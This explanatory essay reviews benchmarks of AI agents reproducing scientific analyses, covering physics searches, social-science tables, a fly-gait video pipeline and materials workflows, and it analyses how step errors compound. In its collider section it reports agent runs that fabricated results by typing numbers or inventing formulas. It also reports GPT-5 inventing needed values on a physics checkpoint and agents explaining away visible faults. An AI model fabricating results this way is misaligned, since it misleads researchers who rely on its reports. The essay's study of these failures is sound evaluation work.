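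To set the pass mark, a physicist did the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were physically plausible and settled questions about definitions and rates. The pair's largest error on any task, 0.33, became the pass mark. Unlike agents working alone, the pair finished by comparing their results with the published counts, and the physicist helped judge whether a discrepancy came from the approximate detector model or from a mistake. The student did much the same when she got 2.4 instead of 1.8. Some of the gap between the pair and the agents may therefore come from access to the answer rather than from expertise.

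Six agents each attempted the ten tasks three times. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent's average error was below 0.33, first for the counts and then for their shape alone (the counts rescaled to add up to one).

| Agent | Counts | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 | 5 |
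| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 | 0 |

The tests date from the first half of 2026 and newer models have come out since, so the error levels are dated, but the difference between the columns is still informative. Getting the shape right requires finding the selection rules in the paper and turning them into code, which the two best agents usually managed. Getting the counts right also requires the rate at which the hypothetical particle is produced and the probabilities of its various decays. On one task, Opus 4.7 had a shape error of only 0.04 but a count error of 11.3, which means its counts were about twelve times the correct value. Faroughy and colleagues found agents looking up the rate for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass, mixing conventions, and computing a rate but not applying it. Some of these are reading errors and others are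 calculation errors.

Faroughy and colleagues also ran a version of the tasks that required only the shape. The shape errors, especially those of the best agents, closely tracked the ones in the full version. The agents didn't get noticeably better at selecting collisions when they had less to do, so they would score higher on the narrower task only because it leaves out the part they do badly. Treating those scores as a measure of whether agents can reproduce a search would be the mistake the critics describe.

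The full tasks also supply a lot of information. The description gives the particle and its mass, the definition of the quantity to plot, the collision energy and the amount of data. It divides the work into three stages: simulate, select and count. The file sets the edges of the bins and specifies how to handle collisions beyond the last one. The designers had already rejected papers whose selection rules were too vague for an outside expert to attempt. The agent still has to find the rules, the rates and the detector settings, which makes a full task a much stronger test of reading than a prepared step. But the agent doesn't have to work out what the product should look like.

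The correct counts are published in the paper or in an online database that the agent can search. The instructions forbid copying them, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the record of each run to see where the submitted numbers came from. It classed 87 percent of the 364 runs as real attempts, 6 percent as failed and 6 percent as fabricated. In typical fabrications, the agent typed in numbers by hand or used an invented formula instead of the simulation. Most fabrications came from Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost none. Faroughy and colleagues left fabricated runs out of the averages, which therefore probably overstate how well the weaker agents did.

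A pass on this check means only that the numbers came from a real simulation. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that its detector simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible. It fixed the fault, but the corrected simulation didn't finish in time and the agent's submission used the faulty counts.

### Results recovered from social science papers

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They tested whether agents could reproduce the tables of 48 papers in economics and political science without the original code. The agents mostly could, at least for the direction and rough size of the effects.

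Despite the title, the agents that wrote the code never saw the papers. A separate language model read each paper in full and wrote a structured summary of the method, without any results. Its instructions were to list every control variable by name, follow each cross-reference and copy what it found there, combine everything the paper states about a variable, and record which observations each table excludes, with the expected sample size. Another step turned the tables into blank templates that kept their row and column labels. Each agent received the summary, the templates and the original data.

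In the warbler project, a summary written to these instructions should contain the number of stations, the 5 percent rule and the fifteen-year rule, so the agent wouldn't have to find any of them in the footnotes. The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can extract a method when people tell it in detail what to look for, and that an agent can then turn the summary into working code. It doesn't test whether one agent, given the paper and the goal, would think to collect these details itself.

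The papers were also unusually well documented. All 48 came from I4Replication, a project whose volunteers had already run the original code to check that it gives the published results. Of the 109 papers in the collection, 59 passed completely, and 48 of those also had enough data and readable tables.

The tables contained 5,149 regression coefficients, which are estimated effects like the warblers' 1.8 days per degree. The three agents that were best at matching the sign of the original coefficients did so for 85 to 91 percent of the coefficients they produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time. More than 80 percent of the coefficients from the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, and 43 percent were within 2 percent of it.

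All these percentages leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. When Kohler and colleagues counted those as misses, the best agent's sign agreement fell from 91 to 74 percent, just below the 75 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

A margin of 1.96 standard errors is also wide for testing whether an agent has followed the method. The warbler slope has a standard error of 0.3, so any estimate from about 1.21 to 2.39 would pass. The student's estimate of 2.4, which she got by missing the footnote, would only just fail, and it has the correct sign. An agent could overlook several details with effects of this size and still appear to have recovered the result.

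### Who is to blame for the failures

Kohler and colleagues also tried to trace each failure to its source. A language-model agent compared the new code with the original and described where they diverged, finding between 374 and 494 divergences for each tested agent. Another model then checked the paper, the summary, the data and the code to find where the information had gone missing. The models traced more than three-quarters of the divergences to a specific cause.

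The largest group of failures occurred because the papers left out or misdescribed something that the original code does. The agents' own errors came second, and for the strongest agents they were a fairly small part of the total. Missing data caused another substantial share. Some failures occurred because the summaries had dropped or garbled information that was in the paper. These were failures to find hidden information, and they were relatively few, although the detailed instructions must have helped keep the number down.

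One of the economics papers doesn't explain how its data record a politician's party. Claude Code assumed that the code 100 meant Democrat, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Elsewhere the paper reports a statistic without specifying which of several versions it used. Claude Code used its software's default, while OpenCode worked out the intended version by hand and got closer to the published numbers. Missing information therefore affects some agents more than others, because some guess better or investigate more before they guess. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents, many of them to read files.

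The agents' guesses also seem unstable. When Kohler and colleagues reran two of the agents on 20 of the papers, about half the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. This could be because an agent fills the same gap in the method differently each time, or because it makes ordinary mistakes.

The study's division of errors between agents and papers is less reliable than its scores. The checking model's rules attribute an error to the paper whenever the paper doesn't mention something that the original code does, even if any economist would have known to do it. The model also applied the rules inconsistently. For one table in a political science paper, several agents replaced the original method for separating direct from indirect effects with something simpler. The model attributed Claude Code's error to the agent, for departing from the summary.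 When other agents made nearly the same substitution, it attributed the error to the paper, for not describing the method. It's hard to see how both verdicts can be right, because the summary came from the paper. The true share of errors made by agents could be considerably higher than the study suggests.

Even so, the study is evidence against the idea that agents generally can't get a method out of a paper. Its result is consistent with Sonnet 4.6's 90 percent score on questions about the content of real papers, and with the shapes that the better agents recovered from the collider searches. In each case, though, someone had told the model what to look for or what the output should contain. The collider agents had the least such help and the worst results, but they also had to simulate their own data and meet a stricter standard, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the help improved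 results.

A direct test would run the same agent on the same papers with different amounts of help. In the warbler project, the agent would first get only the article and its supplement. In a second run, it would also get a note pointing to the caption, the 5 percent rule and the footnote, and any improvement would show how much it loses by overlooking those details. A third run would add the ecologists' answer about whether their model lets the effect vary between stations. If only that answer improved the result, the agent's reading would not be the problem.

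## Planning the steps and carrying them through

An agent can extract every detail of a method and still do the work in a bad order. But this may not be the main reason agents fail at whole projects. When Horstmann and colleagues gave agents a good plan for an analysis of how fruit flies walk, it made almost no difference to the final result.

### Seven stages from video to answer

The analysis comes from optogenetics, in which researchers use light to control chosen neurons. The researchers used ten lines of flies, each with a different small set of neurons that respond to light, and a control group. For each group, they filmed four batches of about ten flies walking around a circular arena and switched the lights on ten times per video. They wanted to know whether the light changes how long a walking fly keeps each foot on the ground, compared with its effect on the controls.

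Getting from the 44 videos to an answer takes seven stages:

1. Body tracking finds each fly's position and orientation in every frame and keeps the flies' identities apart.
2. Registration finds the edge of the arena, converts pixels to millimetres and cleans up gaps in the tracks.
3. Keypoint tracking trains a model to locate 21 points on a fly's body, including the tips of its legs.
4. Feature computation turns the tracks into measures such as speed, following written equations.
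5. Walking classification trains a model to tell when a fly is walking.
6. Gait segmentation decides whether each leg of a walking fly is on the ground or in the air.
7. Statistical comparison tests whether the light affected each line differently from the controls, with separate tests for slow and fast walking.

These stages are bigger than most benchmark steps. They require 447 lines of code on average, compared with 41 for the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, and some would take an expert months to complete.

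Horstmann and colleagues gave agents the work in three forms. In the single-stage tasks, the agent gets one stage with its inputs prepared and has six hours. In the fully instructed pipeline, it gets the raw videos and one long prompt with instructions for every stage, and has 24 hours. In the goal-only pipeline, it also has 24 hours, but the prompt describes only the final comparison, so the agent must work out the stages itself. The fully instructed version is like giving an agent all four warbler steps at once and having it use its own arrival dates in step 3.

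Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex attempted everything three times. Both models also attempted the single stages in a third harness, Terminus-2.

The pass marks reflect what a scientist would accept in place of trusted software. A body tracker has to be at least as accurate as Ctrax, an established tracking program. A keypoint model's errors can be up to 1.5 times those of the scientists' model, and a walking classifier has to be at least 95 percent as accurate as theirs. When a stage runs on many videos, at least 95 percent of them have to meet the standard. The final comparison covers ten lines, two walking speeds and three statistical significance thresholds. The agent has to get all sixty verdicts right, with some leeway for borderline cases.

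The table shows how many of the three trials passed, for single stages and for the fully instructed pipeline.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Codex, alone | Claude Code, pipeline | Codex, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature computation | 3 | 3 | 0* | 1* |
| Walking classification | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
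| Gait segmentation | 0 | 0 | 0* | 0* |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Scored after the evaluators had put correct body tracks into the pipeline.

Results here also depended on the harness. In Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 passed gait segmentation twice. GPT-5.4 failed every trial of registration and keypoint tracking there, although it had passed every trial of both in Codex.

### The same pipeline with and without a plan

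Opus 4.6 passed the final comparison in all six of its single-stage trials, three in each harness. No agent passed it when running the whole pipeline, with or without the stage instructions. Claude Code averaged 4.7 of the ten lines correct in both versions, while Codex averaged 3.0 with the instructions and 2.3 without them.

Even these averages overstate how well the agents did. In the 12 whole-pipeline trials, they had 48 chances to identify a line that the light affected, and they identified one. The 48 chances imply four affected lines per trial, so a script that always answered "not significant" would get about six lines right in each trial, more than either agent averaged.

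The agents planned worse than the scientists when given only the goal. Only the first and last of the scientists' seven stages appeared in every goal-only trial, because the agents sometimes merged the others or replaced them with something cruder. In the trial with the most merging, the agent got one line out of ten right. But an agent could also stay close to the scientists' stages and still fail by taking a poor shortcut in an important one. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was implementing the stages, not discovering them.

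This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The goal-only prompt comes with training data in folders labelled for keypoints, walking, and swing and stance (the two phases of a step), so the labels reveal three of the seven stages. An agent given only videos and a question would have to plan more.

The scores were also too low for a plan to show much benefit. Neither Claude Code nor Codex passed body tracking or gait segmentation even as a single stage, and a good plan can't make a pipeline work when the agent is unable to build two of its stages.

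### Replacing the agents' intermediate results

Horstmann and colleagues took the pipelines that the agents had built with full instructions and replaced some intermediate results with correct ones (oracle inputs) to find out where the pipelines failed.

The researchers first gave the agents good body tracks, since no agent could produce them. The final comparison still failed in all six trials and the average scores barely rose, which suggests that bad tracking was not the only problem in the pipelines.

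Next, the researchers gave the final stage correct inputs from all the earlier stages. Claude Code's comparison code now passed in two of three trials and got 93 percent of the lines right. Codex passed once and got 83 percent right, about as good as its single-stage result. So most of the agents had written a reasonable final analysis but fed it bad data, which came from more than one place.

Some of this failure was predictable from the individual single-stage scores, but their average overstates what the agent can do with the whole project. Claude Code passed 14 of 21 trials, so a reader who saw only the average might expect it to complete the pipeline fairly often, but would expect it to fail after seeing the gait segmentation row.

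The registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification stages are better evidence that the whole project was harder than its parts. The evaluators scored these stages independently of the agent's earlier outputs, so a mistake in body tracking could not lower the scores. The instructions in the fully instructed pipeline were also the same as in the single-stage tasks. Claude Code and Codex together passed 16 of 18 trials when these stages were separate tasks, and 5 of 18 when they were part of the pipeline.

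The drop means different things at different stages. In registration, Claude Code went from two passes to none, but its average score hardly changed, from 1.93 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 is a pass. Its work was nearly the same, with slightly too many videos below the standard. Keypoint tracking got much worse, with Claude Code's average falling from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25.

### Less work on every stage

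Many failures in the long task were basic. The instructions specified how to package the keypoint model and the walking classifier so that the evaluators could load them, but nearly half of these files in the fully instructed pipeline were packaged incorrectly and could not run. The agents did not make such errors when they received the same information in single-stage prompts.

Codex's walking classifiers show how much this can distort a score. They averaged 1.17 as a single stage and 1.12 in the pipeline, but the three pipeline trials varied so widely that one must have scored about 3.4, an excellent result, and the other two zero because they didn't run. A scientist working with Codex could probably have repaired those two in minutes, but an automatic grader gives them no credit.

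The agents also built simpler versions of the stages than they had in the single-stage trials. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer rounds. Codex did not use data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), though it had in every single-stage trial. The walking classifiers left out measurements of how a fly moved over the surrounding frames, which every single-stage classifier had included.

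Both agents had time to spare. Claude Code used an average of 5.0 of the 24 hours allowed for the fully instructed pipeline, and Codex used 1.0. Their average times for the seven separate stages add up to 8.1 and 2.4 hours. Claude Code sometimes ran jobs in parallel, which would save time without reducing the work, but both agents also wrote less than half as much text and code for the whole pipeline as for the seven stages separately. Some of that reduction is legitimate, since an agent doing everything in one session only has to learn the file formats once. It still looks as if the agents spread a limited amount of effort over a bigger job.

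Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to agents' trouble managing long tasks and retrieving details from long instructions. They didn't test those explanations separately, though the remedies may differ. An agent that forgets the file format needs a reminder, while one that takes shortcuts may need a separate session for each stage.

Agents also harmed their results by misjudging run times. In four cases, an agent stopped a training run after claiming it had been going for 13 to 42 times longer than it had. In one of them, Claude Code started training a keypoint model, checked on it 11 minutes later and read 458 minutes, which was the combined time of all the processor cores. The agent concluded the job had been running for more than seven hours and killed it. In another trial, an agent dropped one training method after three rounds because it had "plateaued", then switched to a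 method that started worse and let that one continue.

Claude Code did organise some of the work well. In all six of its whole-pipeline trials, it started a long job in the background and worked on another part of the pipeline in the meantime. This takes some understanding of which stages depend on which, so a general inability to plan is a less likely explanation for the failures.

### Checking the work without a score

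The single-stage trials point to a weakness that has little to do with task length. The agents improved their results when a task came with labelled data and a metric. In keypoint tracking, the prompt set a target for the error, and the agent could measure its own model against the labels. In all 11 trials where an agent tried more than one version, it ended with a better model than it started with, and in nine of them it submitted its best version.

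The prompt for the body-tracking task explained how the evaluators would measure errors, but the agent had no correct tracks to compare with its own. A scientist in this position draws the tracks over the video and looks for missed flies, false detections and swapped identities. In eight trials, the agent produced more than one version. In six of those eight, it submitted a version worse than its best, and in four, it submitted one worse than its first.

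Average scores were very poor, ranging from 0.005 to 0.044, where 1 means matching Ctrax and 0.02 means roughly fifty times as much tracking error as Ctrax. In one submission, every detected position was off to the side of the actual fly, and the program often detected flies where there were none. The agent in that trial never looked at the output, although anyone who watched a few seconds of it would have noticed these errors.

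Looking at their own results often didn't help the agents either. Horstmann and colleagues examined what happened after Claude Code and Codex opened images of their results. Sometimes the agent found a fault and fixed it. But in every task where the agents looked at images, these improvements were less common than failures, in which the agent drew a picture that couldn't answer its question, missed a visible fault, or saw the fault and explained it away.

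In one goal-only trial, Codex cut out small images of individual flies and tried to rotate them so that each fly pointed up. A bug left them crooked. The agent opened an image, noticed the bad alignment and concluded that the fly's wings had confused the measurement. It added a filter to ignore the wings and opened the image again. The alignment had not changed, but the agent judged it acceptable and went on to train its model.

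The contrast between body tracking and keypoint tracking doesn't prove that agents do worse because they lack a score, since the two tasks also differ in other ways. Following several flies as they touch and separate may be harder. Agents also usually passed feature computation without a score, because they could get the equations right on the first attempt.

The history of the keypoint task is more direct evidence. An early version of the prompt contained no success criteria, and the agents' models tended to be poor. When the designers added the error measure and a target but left the task otherwise the same, the agents began to check their progress against the target during development. The researchers don't report how much the scores rose.

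Horstmann and colleagues recommend stating the evaluation criteria in the prompt, but this gives agents what they were worst at supplying themselves. A benchmark made mostly of steps with a clear number to improve will mostly test the kind of work agents do best.

### What is left of the planning argument

The fly study supports the critics' conclusion that step scores are too high, but not the simplest explanation, that agents can't plan. In one condition the agents had the full plan and still failed, and they did worse even on stages that earlier errors could not affect. Task length and poor self-checking account for more of the observed failures than the lack of a plan.

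This evidence comes from one pipeline, with three trials per condition and models from spring 2026. The stages depend unusually heavily on inspecting video, which was a particular weakness of those models. The exact tolerances don't seem to matter much, since 92 percent of the verdicts stayed the same when the researchers doubled them. One exception was gait segmentation, where Codex went from no passes to three, so the claim that it couldn't do this stage at all depends on the tolerance chosen.

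### Later tests that supply or withhold a plan

*ASI-Bench* (2026) tests 18 agent-model combinations on 60 project-sized tasks with different amounts of guidance. Removing the step-by-step guidance lowered scores a great deal, while also removing the name of the method lowered them only a little further, from 29.1 to 26.6. The agents apparently could choose a suitable method but had trouble turning it into a complete procedure, which a prepared list of steps gives them.

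The difference from the fly study may come from what the guidance contained. Step-by-step guidance can include instructions for carrying out a step as well as the order of the steps. An agent that could have worked out the order itself could still benefit from the instructions.

*SANA* (Wijaya, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines writing a plan separately from following it, using a different kind of task. Two small models were given questions that they could answer only by finding and combining several datasets. The models' own plans were similar to the correct one about 80 percent of the time. But GPT-5-mini mostly followed the intended sequence in only 50 percent of its runs without a plan and 57 percent with the correct one. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 19 and 28 percent.

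On the larger of the two question sets, the correct plan raised the share of right answers by 3 points for GPT-5.4-nano and by nearly 10 for GPT-5-mini. Correctly executed data analysis raised it by 8 and 18.5 points, respectively. Both models are weak by current standards, and other language models judged whether they had kept to the plan. Still, the pattern resembles that of the fly study, in which agents had good instructions but drifted from them.

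Reminding agents of the plan seems to help them follow it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix software faults, with eight variations of the plan. A standard plan improved the results, and agents departed from it less often when it was repeated at intervals. A bad plan led to worse results than no plan.

Even a plan that looks sensible can make an agent perform worse. *The Default Trap* (2026) tests agents on tool-use tasks such as retail and airline service. Supplying one of two plans had effects ranging from a 19.4-point drop in success rate to an 8.3-point gain. So an agent that does no better with a plan may not have needed one, may have ignored it, or may have been given one that didn't suit the way it works.

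*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in computational materials science, is the best test so far of task length and guidance together. It takes 94 steps from 15 published studies and links some of them into eight workflows of three or four stages. The prompts come in two versions, one with full guidance and one with some of the guidance on method removed, and the goal and grading are the same in both. The table gives the pass rates, in percent, for three of the models, all in the same harness.

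| Model | Single step, full guidance | Single step, reduced | Workflow, full guidance | Workflow, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 54 | 42 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 | 83 | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 88 | 92 | 75 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resembles the agents in the fly study. It did much worse on workflows even with full guidance, and 11 of its 26 failed workflow runs hit the time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse only when tasks were both longer and less guided. The stronger Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern, passing all 24 of its workflow runs with full guidance and 21 with less.

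Length alone no longer hinders these newer models as it did the fly agents, at least over three or four stages. Withholding guidance matters once the task is long enough that the agent has to organise it. This restores some of the planning argument in a narrower form, since a single step tests neither condition. The evidence is thin, because GPT-5.6 Sol's decline amounts to four more failures in 24 runs and the workflows cover only eight studies. The single steps also come from a different set of tasks, so comparing them with the workflows is rougher than comparing the two workflow columns with each other.

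Here, models that scored higher on single steps also tended to do better on the workflows. Across seven models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 with full guidance and 0.92 with less, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Agents still check their own work poorly, even though length is no longer the problem it was. One of the materials workflows calculates how strongly the magnetism of neighbouring atoms interacts. The agent first has to describe the electrons with compact, localised functions, and the software reports how spread out these functions are. In nine of the 15 failed runs, the agents chose bad settings, and either the spread was four to eight times as large as in the successful runs or the calculation didn't settle on an answer. The agents continued to the next stage despite these warning signs in their own output. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers learn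 to recognise such signs through practice and rarely write them down.

An agent that misses a warning may not do better when someone points it out. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests this with tasks in which an agent estimates unknown quantities by fitting a simulator to data. In some tasks the simulator's physics is wrong, so an agent that trusts it will be too confident. The evaluators told three Claude 5.5 models that the ranges they gave for these quantities assumed a correct simulator and should be widened, but the hint had no effect.

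They then told the models outright about a strategy that works, finding conditions where the simulator is accurate and basing the estimates on those. The typical error halved, but the models also narrowed their ranges, so the true values still fell outside those ranges far too often. They had learned the strategy by watching OpenAI's Astra, which used it without any hint. Astra's ranges contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

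## How errors carry from one step to the next

An agent that overlooks a warning passes its mistake on to every later stage. If it treats the year's first sighting as the arrival date, its slope for the warblers will be wrong even if the agent fits the model perfectly. Prepared steps hide this problem because each one starts from correct inputs. An agent could score well on every step and still rarely finish a project, because there are so many chances to go wrong.

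### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a project has n necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If success at one step has no bearing on success at another, the agent gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole project right with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that passes 80 percent of steps would then finish 41 percent (0.8⁴) of four-step projects like the warbler list. It would finish 4 percent of projects with fourteen steps, the number that Garijo and colleagues wrote out for parts of the tuberculosis study.

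| Success per step | 4 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 90% | 66% | 23% |
| 95% | 81% | 49% |
| 99% | 96% | 87% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent makes it about five times as likely to complete a fourteen-step project. If the model holds, then as step scores climb, whole-task scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

A more general formula works even when the steps aren't independent. It multiplies the chance of getting step 1 right by the chance of getting step 2 right when step 1 is right, and so on to the end. A step test with oracle inputs approximately measures these factors. If the agent instead builds on its own earlier answers, its mistakes lower its later scores, which then underestimate the factors. Raising the average of those scores to the power n therefore counts the same mistakes twice.

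### Where the model breaks

If an agent finds one step of a project hard, it tends to find the others hard too. Suppose an agent passes every step in half of its projects, because it knows the field, and 60 percent of the steps in the other half. Its average is still 80 percent per step, but it finishes 56 percent of four-step projects, compared with 41 percent if it had an independent 80 percent chance of passing each step.

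An agent that succeeds at 80 percent of the steps in four-step projects could complete anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the projects. Across 100 projects, it attempts 400 steps and fails 80. It completes only 20 projects if each failure falls in a different project, but 80 if all the failures fall in the same 20.

Agents can also recover from errors. The student who reproduced the warbler study made two mistakes, in the definition of arrival and the number of stations, and repaired both. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its success rate per step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). If p is 80 percent and r is one half, the rate rises to 90 percent, and the agent finishes 66 percent of four-step projects. An agent has more opportunities to catch and repair errors in a whole project than in a prepared step, because a strange result late in the work can expose an early mistake.

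Some mistakes also do little harm. The student never found out whether the ecologists let the effect of temperature vary between stations, but that choice barely changed the final slope. A benchmark that tested the choice as a separate step could fail an agent whose final slope was fine.

Unequal success rates across steps have the opposite effect, making the formula overestimate how many projects an agent finishes. An agent that always passes three steps and always fails the fourth averages 75 percent. The formula predicts that it will finish 32 percent of four-step projects, but it finishes none. The formula also assumes that an agent does each step as well within a long project as it does separately, which wasn't true in the fly-behaviour study.

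Comparing pⁿ with an actual completion rate therefore gives only the net result of all these effects. The comparison is still useful, because a rate well below pⁿ would mean that something besides ordinary compounding makes whole projects hard.

### Notebooks with cells removed

*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, allows a rough version of this comparison. It tests whether agents can run experiments using the code that researchers publish with their papers. The code comes from obscure projects in language processing and machine learning, which are usually poorly documented. In a typical task, the agent has to install old software libraries, adapt the code to a new dataset, train a small model and report its accuracy.

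The researchers hired experts to solve 45 such tasks in notebooks, documents that divide a program into short cells and keep each cell's output. The average solution had 14 cells. When an expert had to make a decision that the task didn't cover, such as which character separates two fields, the researchers added that decision to the instructions.

The researchers then made 152 sub-problems from the experts' notebooks. Suppose a notebook installs the libraries, loads the data, changes GPU code to run on a CPU, and trains the model. To turn the third step into a sub-problem, the researchers would delete its cells, run the earlier ones in advance, and tell the agent to make the remaining changes and get the training script to run. The agent sees the cells that have already run as part of its own history, so it starts with a working installation and a record of how the expert got there.

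GPT-4o, running in the SWE-agent harness, solved 46.1 percent of the sub-problems and 16.3 percent of the whole tasks. The 45 tasks contained 152 sub-problems, or about 3.4 per task, so under the independence model the expected whole-task score is 0.461^3.4, or roughly 7 percent. The table gives the same calculation, in percent, for all four models that Bogin and colleagues ran in this harness.

| Model | Sub-problems | Whole tasks, predicted | Whole tasks, actual |
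|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.1 | 7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.4 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 9.5 | Below 0.1 | 1.1 |

Taking 46.1 percent as GPT-4o's success rate on whole tasks would overestimate it almost threefold. But every model did better on whole tasks than it would have if steps failed independently. Failures may have clustered in the harder tasks, or the agents may have corrected some of their mistakes.

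The prediction is only a rough guide, partly because the sub-problems can overlap. In each one, the agent must both supply the missing code and reach a goal, such as a successful training run. When several sub-problems from one notebook share a goal, multiplying their scores counts the same work more than once.

The tasks also differ in length, which affects the prediction. If half of them had two sub-problems and the other half about five, the prediction would be 12 percent instead of 7, because the short tasks would be much easier to finish.

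Bogin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of requested values that the agent gets right, so an agent can earn part of a point for a task it did not complete. Mixtral's 1.1 percent is equivalent to half a task. Partial credit can raise scores on whole tasks, but the limits on computation can lower them. An agent could read up to 400,000 tokens (word fragments) for a sub-problem and 600,000 for a whole task, which is one and a half times as many tokens for several times the work.

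Scores also varied widely by type of sub-problem. Agents solved 73 percent of those about running code on an ordinary processor but only 27 percent of those about data. Squaring the average rate of 50 percent gives a 25 percent chance of solving one of each, but multiplying the actual rates gives 20 percent. The difference grows as the number of steps increases and their success rates become more unequal.

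Bogin and colleagues suggest that agents did better when they had a specific error message to work on. Code that needs a missing graphics processor crashes with an error message. A mistake in loading a custom dataset may produce no message, and then the agent trains its model on the wrong data and reports a plausible number. The researchers also checked for outputs showing that a stage had run, such as a message that training had finished. On the sub-problems, GPT-4o produced 74.9 percent of these outputs but only 46.1 percent of the correct answers. Much of its code evidently ran but gave the wrong result, and errors of this kind are the most likely to carry into later steps.

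### A physics problem and its checkpoints

A better test for carried errors would hold the questions fixed and change only the earlier answers. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. More than 50 physicists wrote 71 unpublished problems, called challenges, based on their own research. Each took more than 40 hours to create on average, and the physicists compare them to warm-up exercises a professor might give a new graduate student. Each challenge includes its full setting and conventions, so the model has no paper to read. The model answers with a number, a formula or a short program that a script can grade.

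The physicists also split each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, which the model answers in order in a single conversation. In one version of the test, the model builds only on its own earlier answers. In the other, the researchers give it the expert's answer to each checkpoint before it attempts the next.

The only challenge Zhu and colleagues published in full is about quantum computers, whose basic units, called qubits, are easily disturbed. An error-detecting code stores two "logical" qubits in four physical ones. Many disturbances then leave a trace, so the operator can discard the affected runs. In this problem, an error follows each two-qubit operation, or gate, with probability q, and fifteen kinds of error are equally likely.

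The task in Checkpoint 1 is to calculate how well the four physical qubits match the intended state after a two-gate circuit. Three of the fifteen errors leave this state unchanged, so each gate changes it with probability 12q/15. The answer is (1 − 12q/15)², which is again the independence model, with n = 2.

Checkpoint 2 keeps the circuit but asks about the logical qubits after the operator has discarded every run with a detectable error. The answer is

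1 − (16q²/75) / (1 − 8q/5 + 64q²/75)

If q is 1 percent, discarding those runs reduces the error from about 1.6 percent to 0.002 percent. The solver has to work out which combinations of errors escape detection. The physicist who wrote the problem thinks a patient person could do this by hand.

Checkpoint 3 uses a different circuit, with five gates and an extra qubit to detect errors. The answer is a fraction containing powers of q up to the fifth, and the solver needs a program that tracks how errors spread through the circuit.

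This last checkpoint repeats the challenge question word for word. The first two concern another circuit and a capable solver could skip them, so they are practice for the challenge rather than steps in solving it. The table shows how many of five attempts GPT-5 got right when using its own earlier answers at the checkpoints.

| GPT-5 version | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Challenge |
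|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Can run code | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Can run code and search the web | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Without tools, GPT-5 passed 10 of 15 checkpoint attempts, or 67 percent. The independence model predicts that GPT-5 would solve the full challenge 30 percent of the time at that rate, but it never did. Carried errors can't explain this, because GPT-5 got the first two checkpoints right every time and still failed the third, and giving it the expert's answers made no difference. The problem's author found that GPT-5 had invented the numbers it needed. When it could run code, it solved the same question in most attempts.

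### Reading the gaps in CritPt

In 2025, GPT-5 without tools solved 5.7 percent of the challenges in the whole test set. It solved 15.3 percent of the checkpoints when it relied on its own earlier answers and 20.0 percent when it received the expert's answers.

Of these comparisons, the gap between 15.3 and 20.0 percent comes closest to measuring carried errors, since both scores use the same questions in the same order. It understates the effect on later checkpoints, because it includes the first checkpoint in each challenge, which has no earlier answer to replace. The test set has 70 challenges and 187 checkpoints, so 117 checkpoints follow an earlier one. If the whole gain falls on those 117, it averages about 7.5 points across them.

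Some of that gain probably comes from the hint a correct answer provides, rather than from removing carried errors. The answer shows the model what kind of expression to expect and whether its method was right. Zhu and colleagues mention this as one purpose of the test. An expert answer can therefore help with the next checkpoint even when that checkpoint doesn't use the earlier result.

Carried errors can't explain the gap between 5.7 and 15.3 percent, because the model relied on its own answers in both cases. The sequence of questions may have helped it find a method, which would support the critics' argument about planning. But many checkpoints are also easier than the challenge. Some require an intermediate result, while others are simplified versions, such as the same problem in one dimension instead of several, or special cases, such as very high temperatures. A model that can solve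 only the one-dimensional version will score higher on checkpoints than on challenges, even if it has no trouble working out the next step.

One could separate the effect of guidance from that of difficulty by comparing a challenge with a final checkpoint that has the same wording. In the quantum example, both versions of GPT-5 with tools had one more success in five at the checkpoint. We would expect a difference in this direction if the earlier questions helped, but it could easily be chance.

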